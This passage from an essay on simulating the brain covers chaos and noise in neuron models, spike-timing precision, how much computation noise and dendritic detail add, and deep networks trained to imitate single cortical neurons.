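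Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, tested a much smaller disturbance in a more detailed model, a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They fixed the model's random numbers so that it would repeat exactly, then gave every neuron a 1-picoampere current pulse lasting 0.1 milliseconds. The pulse was near the solver's resolution limit and shifted most of the affected spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds, or two ordinary time steps. The voltages still eventually diverged about as far as they did after larger disturbances.

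Critics can therefore object that no practical simulation will track a particular brain's exact future. This objection is sound and would still hold on a faster computer.

### Which results survive

Some results of a simulation are reliable even when the network is chaotic. In *Pseudo-Lyapunov exponents and predictability of Hodgkin-Huxley neuronal network dynamics*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2010) simulated 100 Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each connected to all the others and driven by random input spikes. The neurons fired independently when the connections were weak and almost together when they were strong. The network was chaotic at intermediate coupling strengths, from about 0.263 to 0.395 millisiemens per square centimetre.

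Sun and colleagues repeated the simulation with steps from 0.0625 down to 0.002 milliseconds and compared each result with a run that used far shorter steps:

| Quantity | Weak or strong coupling | Chaotic range |
|---|---|---|
| Voltages of individual neurons after about 1 second | Converge | Do not converge |
| Average firing rate over about 65 seconds | Converges | Agrees to better than about 1 per cent |
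| Growth rate of small errors | Converges | Converges |

Halving the time step cut the voltage error by a factor of about 16, except in the chaotic range, where shorter steps did not bring the voltages any closer to the reference run.

The chaos came from the connections between neurons. When Sun and colleagues gave a test neuron the same input as a neuron in the network but did not let it send spikes back, small errors in its voltage always died away. The network was still chaotic when smooth synaptic inputs replaced the abrupt ones, so the smoothness that helps a solver within one cell does not prevent chaos in the network.

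Whether a network is chaotic also depends on the neuron model. *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (Monteforte and Wolf, 2010) studied networks in which inhibition roughly cancels excitation, as it appears to do in the cortex. It used theta neurons, a simple model that includes the instability at the start of a spike, and found chaos in all of the networks. Earlier studies of similar inhibitory networks of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons had found irregular firing without chaos.

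Monteforte and Wolf also calculated that the whole network loses roughly one bit of information about its past state per spike per neuron. If a human brain's 86 billion neurons behaved like their model and each fired 0.1 to 1 times a second, an exact prediction would need 10^10 to 10^11 more bits of information about the starting state for each additional second predicted.

### How noisy real neurons are

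Sandberg and Bostrom reply that a brain would not repeat itself either, so a simulation only has to behave as that brain might have behaved. In the same way, a climate model can get the frequency of storms right without predicting the weather on a given day.

The reply holds only if the noise in real neurons is larger than the solver's error, and there is good evidence that it is. Synapses are even less reliable than ion channels. In slices of rat cortex, a spike releases neurotransmitter at a synapse between layer 5 cells of one common type about 50 per cent of the time, and Nolte and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10 per cent in the living animal.

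*The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision in a Detailed CA3 Neuron Model* compares how far each source of noise shifts the spikes of a simulated cell from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* gives these figures:

| Source of noise | Variation in spike time |
|---|---|
| Random release of neurotransmitter | 1 to 7 ms, with a mean of 2.5 ms |
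| Varying effect of each released packet | 0.03 to 0.6 ms, depending on the synapse |
| Random opening of ion channels | 0.02 to 0.15 ms |
| All sources together | about 3 ms on average |

Singh and Levy (2017), in *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding*, found a similar ranking of noise sources in a model of a cortical cell. Synapses were the largest source, followed by sodium channels and then thermal noise.

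Nolte and colleagues measured the effect of this noise on a network by saving the state of their model and resuming it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the difference between the two runs had grown to more than half of its final value. Random synapses alone made the runs diverge almost as fast. Adding an artificial noise current sped up the divergence further only when the current made the voltage at the cell body fluctuate by about 1 millivolt. By this standard, random numerical errors well below 1 millivolt would add little to the divergence that the synapses already cause.

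Recordings from living rats suggest even more noise. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) found that one extra spike in a cortical neuron leads to about 28 extra spikes among the cells it connects to. They concluded from a theoretical analysis that this amplification makes membrane potentials vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a way that carries no information.

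A neuron's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, so noise of 0.8 to 1.6 millivolts leaves between 64 and 128 distinguishable levels, or 6 to 7 bits. London and colleagues' figures leave only 22 to 45 levels, or about 4.5 to 5.5 bits.

### Why a small bias is worse than noise

A program may still need more than 7 bits to store each voltage. Noise pushes the voltage up as often as down, but a numerical error may push it the same way every time.

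The leaking capacitor from the first section shows the difference. Suppose a program stores its voltage in millivolts as a 16-bit floating-point number. Near −70, neighbouring values in this format are 0.0625 millivolts apart, which is far smaller than the noise in a real cell. With steps of 0.01 milliseconds, the first update should raise the voltage by 0.03 millivolts. But the nearest value the program can store is still −70, so the voltage never changes, and a cell that should fire about 91 times a second never fires. Shorter steps would make the problem worse because each update would be even smaller.

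Random rounding fixes this problem. If the program rounds up to the next value with probability 0.48 and otherwise rounds down, the average change is the correct 0.03 millivolts. Individual rounding errors are sometimes larger than before, but they cancel over many steps. Ordinary 32-bit numbers avoid the problem more simply, since their values near −70 are less than 0.00001 millivolts apart.

Leaving biological noise out of a model can also introduce a bias. *Thalamocortical synapses in the cat visual system in vivo are weak and unreliable* compares simulations of a visual cortex cell with reliable and unreliable synapses. Both versions received the same total input, and their average voltage stayed below the firing threshold of −55 millivolts. The cell with unreliable synapses fired more often because its voltage fluctuated more and so crossed the threshold more often. Replacing each random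 synapse with its average would therefore have given the wrong firing rate.

The effect of a bias depends on the state of the network. In Sun and colleagues' simulations, raising the coupling strength tenfold at the weak end, from 0.025 to 0.263, increased the average firing rate only from 28 to 29 spikes per second. Raising it by less than half within the chaotic range, from 0.275 to 0.395, increased the rate from about 28 to 44. An error of a few per cent in synaptic strength would be harmless in the first case, but in the second it could easily exceed the numerical error.

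A consistent error in spike timing could build up through learning. In Izhikevich and Edelman's model, each excitatory synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on whether the incoming spike came before or after the receiving dendrite fired. A solver that always records spikes slightly late on one side of a synapse could therefore strengthen synapses that should weaken. Random timing errors would largely average out over thousands of spikes.

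Matching the usual statistics may not be enough to show that a simulation is right. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, built a neuron model in which they could adjust how sharply each spike begins. Sharper onsets greatly reduced the rate at which networks of these neurons lost information about their past, and sharp enough onsets eliminated chaos in some networks. Yet the distribution of firing rates and the irregularity of the spikes hardly changed. Sharper onsets also slowed the loss of information in a model of a full cortical column with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses.

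Two simulations can therefore have almost the same firing rates but respond very differently to a disturbance. To test whether a simulation behaves as the original brain might have, researchers would also have to compare how each responds to small changes and to real stimuli.

### Firing rates and exact timing

The accuracy a simulation needs also depends on how the brain uses spikes. London and colleagues argue that individual spikes are too easily disturbed for their exact times to be reliable, so the cortex probably uses mainly a rate code, in which only the number of spikes over some period matters. If they are right, a simulation can shift spikes by several milliseconds with little effect, as long as the average rates are correct.

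Nolte and colleagues found that neurons can fire at precise times despite noise. They fed their model spike trains recorded from the thalamus of a rat as its whiskers moved. The voltages still diverged between runs, but some neurons fired at the same time in every run, to within about a millisecond. The thalamus supplied only 7 per cent of the connections onto cells in layer 4 and a smaller share in the deeper layers, and most of the reliable cells needed the rest of the network to amplify that input. The connections that spread errors during spontaneous activity can therefore also make the response to a stimulus reliable.

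Recordings from living animals also show precise responses. In mice exploring objects with their whiskers, more than 70 per cent of spikes from excitatory layer 4 neurons came in millisecond-scale periods after a touch. The number of spikes also varied less from touch to touch than it would with purely random firing.

Some parts of the brain need even finer timing. To locate a sound, cells in the brainstem compare when it reaches each ear. These times differ by at most about 0.7 milliseconds, and people can detect differences of around 0.01 milliseconds, less than half the usual time step in a detailed simulation. Individual cells are less precise, so the brain presumably combines signals from many of them. A simulation could do the same, but only if its timing errors were not biased towards one ear.

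Even in the noisy hippocampal cell, how precisely a spike was timed depended on the input. When the voltage rises steeply, it crosses the threshold so quickly that noise has little time to act. *The Effect of Neural Noise on Spike Time Precision* reports that spike times varied by as little as 0.2 milliseconds in such cases, and by as much as 10 milliseconds when the voltage rose slowly. A single tolerance for every spike would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

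Irregular firing is not proof of noise either. In the model from *Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory*, the output neurons follow deterministic rules, but their spikes look random and occur at different times in different trials. A simulation that replaced these neurons with random ones firing at the same rates might lose any effect of their coordination.

Single cells can also affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* describes experiments in which stimulating one neuron in the motor cortex moved a whisker, and stimulating one in the sensory cortex produced a weak but measurable change in behaviour. In *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, researchers used light to trigger spikes in single neurons of awake mice. The effect spread widely through the surrounding cortex, and a decoder could locate its origin despite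 the ongoing activity.

Izhikevich and Edelman thought their result could mean either that individual spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns count, or that every spike helps determine what the brain does next. These readings are compatible, because an extra spike may change which of several possible actions an animal takes without changing how likely each action was. The third premise requires only that the simulation get those probabilities right in every situation it is meant to cover.

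Storing precise spike times takes little extra data. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, points out that a neuron firing about once a second conveys roughly 10 bits per spike if the time is precise to a millisecond. Precision to a microsecond doubles this to 20 bits. Calculating the times that accurately can take much more computation, because it may need shorter time steps or interpolation.

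### What noise adds to the computation

If noise has to be in the model, the simulation has to generate it. For synapses, the work comes mainly when a spike arrives. In the scheme that Nolte and colleagues used, each synapse has a release site that is either full or empty. When a spike arrives, the program takes these steps:

1. It updates the release probability, which depends on how recently the synapse was last active.
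2. If the site is empty, it draws a random number to decide whether the site has refilled. The probability of this is 1 − e^{−t/τ}, where t is the time since the previous spike and τ is a recovery time.
3. If the site is full, it draws another random number to decide whether the synapse releases its neurotransmitter.

At ten operations for each exponential, this comes to perhaps 40 operations per spike, compared with only a few for a fixed synapse. The program saves some work when release fails, because the receiving cell's conductance doesn't change. Christiano's estimate is lower. According to Open Philanthropy, he expects sampling the release of ten packets of neurotransmitter to 8 bits of precision to take about as much energy as one FLOP.

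Synapses also release neurotransmitter spontaneously. Izhikevich and Edelman simulated one such release per synapse per second during the first half-hour of model time. At that rate, spontaneous releases would be at least as frequent as the 0.1 to 1 spikes per second that Carlsmith assumes. A program can replace the many independent random sources on one compartment with an equivalent single source that has their total rate.

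The cost of channel noise depends much more on the method. For a channel with one open and one closed state, the cheapest method adds a random term to the equation for x, the fraction of channels that are open:

dx/dt = α(1 − x) − βx + √((α(1 − x) + βx)/N) ξ(t)

Here α and β are the opening and closing rates, N is the number of channels and ξ(t) is white noise, a signal that varies independently from moment to moment. The random term shrinks as N grows, and removing it leaves the ordinary gating equation. The earlier estimate for a detailed cell assumed 16 gates and about 900 operations per compartment. If generating one random number takes 15 operations, adding noise to every gate raises the total to about 1,140. The noise also makes the equation rough, so high-order solvers lose much of their advantage.

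A more faithful method counts how many channels are in each state and randomly draws how many switch during each step. Nolte and colleagues did this for a potassium channel in their model's 1,137 irregularly firing inhibitory neurons. The amount of computation grows with the number of states, not the number of channels. The Hodgkin-Huxley potassium channel, with four gates, has five states and eight possible transitions, and the sodium channel has eight states and 20 transitions. At 50 operations per draw, these 28 transitions take 1,400 operations per step, compared with 150 for the Hodgkin-Huxley model's three ordinary gates.

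Simulating every channel separately in a neuron with a million channels, each updated 40,000 times a second at ten operations per update, would need 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. That is nearly 60 times the earlier estimate for the whole detailed cell. In the hippocampal model, channel noise shifted spikes by an average of at most 0.15 milliseconds, so few simulations would gain much from modelling channels separately, except perhaps those of very thin fibres.

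All of these estimates assume that the randomness follows simple rules. Erik De Schutter, a computational neuroscientist at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, considers this an open question for synapses. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Erik De Schutter, September 17, 2019*, he says that only about 20 per cent of spikes trigger neurotransmitter release, that nobody has fully explained why, and that network models almost never include this effect. A draw from a simple distribution might be enough to model it, but the brain might control the randomness in more complicated ways.

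In that case the program would have to model whatever controls the release, possibly down to individual chemical reactions. De Schutter describes three-dimensional models that do this at a resolution of about 100 nanometres. A piece of dendrite 20 micrometres long and 1 micrometre in radius, which is a single compartment in an ordinary detailed model, would contain about 63,000 cubes 100 nanometres wide.

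## How much of the neuron has to be modelled

By the earlier counts, Hay and colleagues' model of a layer 5 cell takes more than a million times as much computation as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. The choice of solver or number format matters far less, so the computation needed for a brain simulation depends mostly on how much detail the modeller can leave out.

The fourth premise is that the electrical equations include everything that matters. Many who accept this premise also expect a much reduced version of those equations to be enough.

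### How well simple models predict real spikes

One way to test a simple model is to give it the same input as a real neuron and compare their spikes. Carlsmith collects results from many such tests, including these:

| Model | What it had to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire with a moving threshold | Pyramidal cell, random current | 59.6% of spikes |
| The same | Inhibitory cell, random current | 81.6% of spikes |
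| Several simplified models, in a 2012 review | Pyramidal cells, fluctuating current | 60 to 82% of predictable spikes |
| The same | Fast-spiking inhibitory cells, fluctuating current | 60 to 100% of predictable spikes |
| Two compartments | Layer 5 pyramidal cell, current into cell body and upper dendrite | 50% of spikes, or 72% after scaling |
| Integrate-and-fire with a smooth spike onset and adaptation | A more detailed model, random synaptic conductances | 96% of spikes, to within 2 ms |

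A real cell does not fire identically each time it receives the same current, and the terms "predictable" and "scaled" mean that the figures are adjusted for this variation. The two-compartment model matched only half of the cell's spikes, but the cell's own spikes matched from one repeat to the next only about 70 per cent of the time. Dividing 50 by 70 gives roughly the 72 per cent in the table.

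In most of these experiments, an electrode injected current directly into the cell body. In a living brain, the current comes from thousands of synapses and reaches the cell body through the dendrites. The tests show that a simple rule can describe how a cell body turns current into spikes, but they don't test what the dendrites do to the input first. De Schutter told Open Philanthropy that researchers still have no reliable way to measure how a neuron responds to a specific pattern of synaptic input. The last result in the table doesn't depend on an electrode, but it compares one model with another rather than with a real neuron.

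The retina is easier to test because researchers can control the light that enters it and record the spikes that leave. One simple model applies a single nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the light signals. According to a 2016 talk by the neuroscientist Markus Meister, the model's output had a correlation of 80 per cent with the real response to a film of natural scenes, while repeated responses of the real cells had a correlation of 85 to 90 per cent with one another. The model's score reflects the effects of any dendritic processing between the light and the spikes. But some prominent forms of dendritic processing do not occur in the retina, so the result may not carry over to the cortex.

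A model with a high score can also fail in an important way. Stephen Baccus, another neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, gave the example of a model of vision that misses a tiger hiding in the bushes. Its average error might be small, but an animal that relied on it could be killed.

### The crab's stomach and the locust's escape

In a few small circuits, researchers know roughly what the neurons are for, so they can test whether a model does the same job. One is the stomatogastric circuit of crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons whose rhythmic firing controls the muscles of the stomach. Eve Marder and her collaborators reproduced its rhythms using Hodgkin-Huxley-type models with one compartment per cell.

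In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of the circuit, varying synapse strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced very similar rhythms. A model can therefore reproduce such a rhythm without precise measurements of every conductance.

Marder pointed out that a neural circuit has to move smoothly from one mode of operation to another, just as an animal can change gradually from walking slowly to walking quickly. The crab circuit's biological mechanisms help it do this, but most computational models cannot reproduce the transitions. A model could therefore have the right rhythm and still behave wrongly when conditions change. Marder also noted that researchers need to know what a circuit does before they can tell which details matter, and for most of the brain they do not know this.

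Locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects. Researchers think its dendrites and cell body together carry out something close to logarithms, multiplication and addition. A program could perform those operations directly, without simulating ion channels. This supports using models simpler than an ion-channel simulation, but not as simple as the point neuron, which leaves out the dendrites that do part of the calculation.

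Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the microscopic worm *C. elegans*, warned of a selection effect. Researchers may have published successful simple models only of circuits that are themselves simple, because such models fail on the others. In that case, the successes would be weak evidence about the rest of the brain.

Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, offered another explanation for the pattern. Researchers can identify, measure and control the inputs and outputs of circuits near the senses and muscles, but not those of circuits deep in the cortex. Simple models of the cortex may therefore be missing because nobody can test them properly. This weakens the objection but gives no evidence that cortical neurons are simple. There is also reason for caution in the case of the worm, which has only about 300 neurons. According to Larson, no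 model captured even half of the biological behaviour of its nervous system, although Carlsmith does not think a shortage of computing power is the main obstacle.

### What a branching dendrite can add

A point-neuron model leaves out the local spikes of dendrites, which seem to be common. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites produced spikes five times as often as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep and ten times as often during exploration. The researchers suggested that dendritic spikes might use most of the energy in neural tissue. The brain's energy is scarce, so Carlsmith infers that the spikes probably do something useful.

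Modelling these local effects need not take much computation. In 2003, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel built a two-layer network to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal cell. *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that each unit in the first layer represents a dendritic branch that applies a nonlinear function to its inputs, and the second layer represents the threshold at the cell body. The network accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the cell's firing rate, compared with 82 per cent for a one-layer network.

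Dario Amodei, then another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that a dendrite's shape limits how much such effects can add. In a branching tree, inputs join one another only where branches meet, so the number of nonlinear operations on sums of inputs cannot exceed the number of inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with 1,000 inputs, counting one FLOP for each addition and ten for each nonlinear function:

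- A point neuron adds 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear function, which takes 1,010 FLOPs.
- A neuron with ten dendritic subunits adds 100 inputs in each and applies a nonlinear function to each sum, which takes 10 × 110 = 1,100 FLOPs. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final function, for another 20. The total is 1,120.

Modelling the dendrites adds only 11 per cent to the FLOPs. In the extreme case, where every input has its own nonlinear function, the total is 11,010 FLOPs, about 11 times as many as for the point neuron.

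The result depends on counting one FLOP for every input at every time step. Many programs save work by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 synapses is active once a second, one spike arrives per millisecond on average, and the point neuron needs 11 FLOPs per millisecond. Updating ten subunits every millisecond raises this to 121, and updating 100 raises it to 1,111, which is 101 times the point neuron's total. A program might avoid some of this work by collecting the inputs over several time steps and then calculating all the output spikes for that period at once, as Christiano suggested.

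The argument also assumes that signals travel only from the tips of the dendrites to the cell body. Spikes can travel back into the dendrites and change how they respond to later inputs, so a subunit may need its own memory as well as a nonlinear function. The tree shape still limits which branches can affect each other directly, which Hines's method exploits, but it does not limit how complicated each branch can be. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was not persuaded by arguments that treat dendrites as small multi-layer networks, which take little computation.

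Some of Carlsmith's experts gave a different argument for simplicity, which is that a neuron handles little information. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second timed to the millisecond, a neuron takes in roughly 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends out about 10. But a task with little input and output can still require a lot of computation. The 240-digit number RSA-240 fits into about 800 bits, and finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time. Neurons presumably do nothing like this, so the argument may be right about them, but it is incomplete without a further reason to think that the mapping from input to output is simple.

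### A deep network that imitates one cell

The best-known evidence for complexity comes from *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021). The paper measured how large an artificial neural network had to be to imitate a detailed model of a neuron. If a small network could do it, the neuron's response to its inputs would be simple, however complicated its biology.

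The simulated neuron was the layer 5 cell of Hay and colleagues, divided into 639 compartments. Each compartment had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for 1,278 inputs in all. Random spikes arrived at the synapses at varying rates, and the cell fired about once a second in response. The network received only the input spikes, in bins of 1 millisecond. For each millisecond, it had to predict the voltage at the cell body and whether the cell fired.

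They scored the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Cell | Network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |
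| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
| Layer 5 cell with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels | 0.9911 |

The seven-layer network also explained 94.6 per cent of the variation in the voltage, with a typical error of 0.71 millivolts.

Most of the difficulty came from the NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the activity of neighbouring synapses. This current also fades over about 70 milliseconds, compared with 3 for the other excitatory receptors in the model. A network that imitates the cell must therefore track many combinations of inputs in different places and at different times. Yet a single branch with nine NMDA synapses needed only four hidden units, so the full network is large because it has to capture many simple interactions across the whole dendritic tree.

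A model with an AUC of 0.99 can still raise many false alarms for each real spike when spikes are rare. At the threshold Beniaguev and colleagues chose, the network predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without one. That is about two false alarms a second, for a cell that fires once a second. Many of these may be near misses, because a spike predicted 1 millisecond late counts as an error. Timing errors that small would be harmless in many circuits, if the third premise is right.

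Carlsmith converted the network's size into a rate of computation. The first layer has 128 channels, each combining 1,278 inputs over 35 milliseconds, so it needs 1,278 × 35 × 128, or about 5.7 million, multiplications per update. The other six layers need 128 × 35 × 128 each, or about 3.4 million together. The total of about 9.2 million matches the number of trainable parameters that *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* gives for the network. With one addition for each multiplication and 1,000 updates a second, the network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to model one neuron.

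This is about as much arithmetic as solving the cell's equations directly. At the earlier estimate of 900 FLOPs per compartment per step, simulating 639 compartments at 40,000 steps a second takes 2.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s. The network still ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation, probably because it takes 1,000 steps per simulated second instead of tens of thousands, and graphics processors are very good at the large multiplications within each step. From the speed-up, Carlsmith made what he called a very loose estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s for the detailed model. The operation count suggests that his estimate is several hundred times too high.

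### Why the network's size is an upper bound

If a network imitates the cell, its size is sufficient, but a smaller network might also work. Training adjusts the weights gradually and can miss a good solution, so when a small network fails, the fault may lie only in the training. Beniaguev and colleagues acknowledged this and noted that they had tried only two types of network. They published their data so that others could look for smaller networks that work.

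The bound applies to the model cell under the kind of input used in the study. If a real neuron does things the model does not, imitating it might take a larger network. The size of the network is also a poor measure of how much useful work the cell does. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, even though a hurricane cannot do everything a supercomputer can.

Later work lowered the bound a great deal. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that the original networks had nearly reached their best performance with four layers. A much larger reduction came from Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, who designed a network to resemble a neuron more closely. For each millisecond, it takes these steps:

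1. Each input spike adds to a trace that fades over about 5 milliseconds.
2. A small network with one hidden layer combines the traces with the contents of about 20 memory units and proposes a change to each unit.
3. Each memory unit fades at its own rate and adds the proposed change.
4. A weighted sum of the memory units gives the voltage and the probability of a spike.

The original network had no such memory and had to reprocess a long stretch of past input every millisecond. A second version, Branch-ELM, first sums the inputs from neighbouring synapses into 45 branch totals and passes only those totals to the small network.

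Spieler and colleagues trained these models on data published by Beniaguev and colleagues. The last column below is a rough estimate that counts two FLOPs per parameter per millisecond and leaves out the computation for synaptic trace decay.

| Model | Parameters | AUC | Approximate FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^6 |
| Seven-layer network | 9.2 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^10 |
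| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^8 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 1 × 10^8 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Smaller Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 1 × 10^7 |

The smallest successful model has about 1,700 times fewer parameters than the seven-layer network. It requires 10^7 FLOP/s, which is roughly nine times Izhikevich's figure for a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron and hundreds of times less than solving the detailed equations requires.

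This particular cell falls between a point neuron and a deep network in complexity. Its response is far simpler than the seven-layer network made it seem, and adding up the inputs within each branch loses almost no accuracy. But the leaky integrate-and-fire model did badly, even though it was trained on the same data. The accurate models needed between 10 and 20 memory units, and they did much worse without the hidden layer that mixes inputs nonlinearly.

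Branch-ELM also needs information about which synapses are neighbours, and its accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues scrambled the order of the synapses. A copy of a real brain would need this information for every cell.

The same kind of model has since been used to test whether complex neurons are useful. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) trained networks of these model neurons to predict text. Each network had a fixed number of parameters, which could be used for more neurons or for more complex ones. The best networks used neurons of intermediate complexity. With four times as many parameters, the best choice moved from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each. This result concerns matching the brain's abilities, but it suggests that complex neurons may be an efficient design rather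 than a mere accident of biology.

### Shrinking a detailed model

Modellers can also simplify the equations without training a network on the cell's inputs and outputs. The oldest method comes from Wilfrid Rall, who showed that a dendritic tree without active channels looks, from the cell body, like a single cable of varying thickness. Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025), in *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, give the formula for its diameter:

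d_eq(X) = (Σ dⱼ(X)^{3/2})^{2/3}

where dⱼ is the diameter of branch j and X is the electrical distance from the cell body. Three branches that are each 1 micrometre thick become one cable 2.1 micrometres thick. Replacing 200 compartments with 20 in this way would make the calculation about ten times smaller.

Merging the branches makes synapses that were on separate branches share one voltage, so an NMDA spike can no longer stay within a single branch. The formula is exact only for membranes without the voltage-sensitive channels that cause much of a dendrite's complexity.

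*Learning Hybrid Biophysical Neuron Models with Neural ODEs* (2026) models a cell from the hippocampus as a single compartment and trains a small neural network to supply the current that arrives from the dendrites. The model closely matched the voltage at the cell body of a fully detailed version and ran up to 10 times faster. Without the dendritic current, one compartment could not reproduce the recordings.

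Other researchers train networks to replace whole collections of detailed models. Modellers often fit many versions of a cell to the same recordings, which can take hundreds of thousands of processor hours, according to *Conditional Flow Matching for Single-Neuron Electrophysiology* (2026). Each version always responds the same way to the same input, whereas a real cell varies. The method in that paper learns the range of voltages that may follow a given current. *Capturing Membrane Dynamics and Spike Timing of Human Neurons at Scale* (2026) extends an earlier network from a single human neuron to an entire cell type, defined by which genes are active. This matters for large simulations because training a separate network for each of billions of cells would be impractical. But like the early point-neuron tests, a network that learns responses to an injected current does not capture how dendrites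 combine synaptic inputs.

*A faster way to model neuronal circuitry* (Davison and Appukuttan, 2022) discusses using such networks in place of detailed neurons in large simulations. Small errors could add up there, because each network would receive spikes from other networks instead of from the simulated cell it was trained on.

### Human neurons may be harder

Most of these results concern rat cells. Shapira and colleagues review models of human pyramidal neurons from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, based on tissue removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. In these models, about 25 NMDA spikes could occur independently in different parts of the dendrites, compared with 14 in the same type of rat cell. Artificial networks of every depth tested also imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

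Some human dendrites produce a calcium spike that is largest when the input is just above the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. Such a dendrite can respond to either of two groups of synapses but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or (XOR). A neuron that only adds its inputs and applies a threshold cannot compute XOR.

Human neurons can also follow faster inputs, which fluctuate 400 to 600 times a second, against 100 to 200 in rats. Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the size of the human dendrites, which draw charge away from the cell body quickly and make the spike begin more sharply. A point neuron has no dendrites, but a modeller could imitate their effect by sharpening the start of the spike.

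A network just large enough for a rat neuron may therefore be too small for a human one. The difference in difficulty is evidence that human neurons are more complex, but it does not give a new figure for the computation needed, for the same reason the seven-layer network did not.

### What the electrical equations leave out

All these networks and reduced models imitate electrical models, so their success provides no evidence about processes that the electrical models omit. The most important of these is plasticity, the set of changes by which the brain learns. Synapses strengthen and weaken, and neurons alter their ion channels and thresholds, grow new connections and lose old ones. Neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust the behaviour of many synapses or cells at once), glia (the brain's main non-neuronal cells) and gene activity all affect which synapses change.

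Many of these processes are slow compared with a spike:

| Process | Typical timescale |
|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synaptic strength | Hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds |
| Chemical signals set off by some neuromodulators | Seconds or longer |
| Changes in gene activity | Minutes or longer |
| Growth and loss of dendritic spines | 3 to 5 per cent of spines in two weeks, in adult mice |

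Carlsmith argues that slow processes should add little computation, because a program needs to update them only occasionally. Simple learning rules change a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it and take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. For a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, updating each synapse once per spike at 5 FLOPs takes 500 to 50,000 FLOP/s, far less than a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron needs.

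The program saves no computation if it has to update every synapse continuously. Some forms of plasticity depend on spike-timing differences of a few milliseconds, and in some theories each synapse has several interacting variables. Updating all synapses every millisecond, again at 5 FLOPs each, would take 5 to 50 million FLOP/s per neuron. At the upper end, learning would need several times as much computation as the smallest successful Branch-ELM.

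Learning also limits how far a modeller can simplify the rest of the cell. The networks that imitate the layer 5 cell produce only its spikes and the voltage at its cell body. If a synapse changes according to the calcium or voltage in its own part of the dendrite, these networks do not provide the values needed to calculate that change. A detailed model does, but it requires far more computation.

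Chemistry inside the cell might matter in other ways. The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla has estimated that a neuron's chemical computation takes about a million operations a second, roughly as many as a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron. Tracking the molecules themselves would take far more. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates imply about 10^16 FLOP/s per neuron to model the states of protein complexes, and about 10^32 to model the random behaviour of individual molecules. No present computer could do either for a whole brain, so a practical simulation has to replace most molecular events with simpler rules.

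Researchers do not know all those rules. According to Carlsmith, they have not agreed on how the brain learns and do not understand much of the molecular machinery at synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues say that a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and their connections, is not enough to explain how the brain's circuits work.

How much of this a simulation can omit depends on how long a period it covers. A few seconds of activity may need only short-term changes in the synapses, because new connections hardly have time to form. A simulation of a person learning a language over several months would also need the slower processes, though these take less computation because they are slow. The fourth premise is therefore weakest for long simulations, where chemistry and growth change the circuit.

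### Where neuroscientists disagree

Neuroscientists do not agree on how much detail a model needs. Among those Carlsmith interviewed, Anthony Zador was one of the clearest in favouring simple models. He believes that integrate-and-fire models, or something like them, adequately capture what a neuron contributes to the brain's information processing, and does not think a model needs the details of synaptic conductances.

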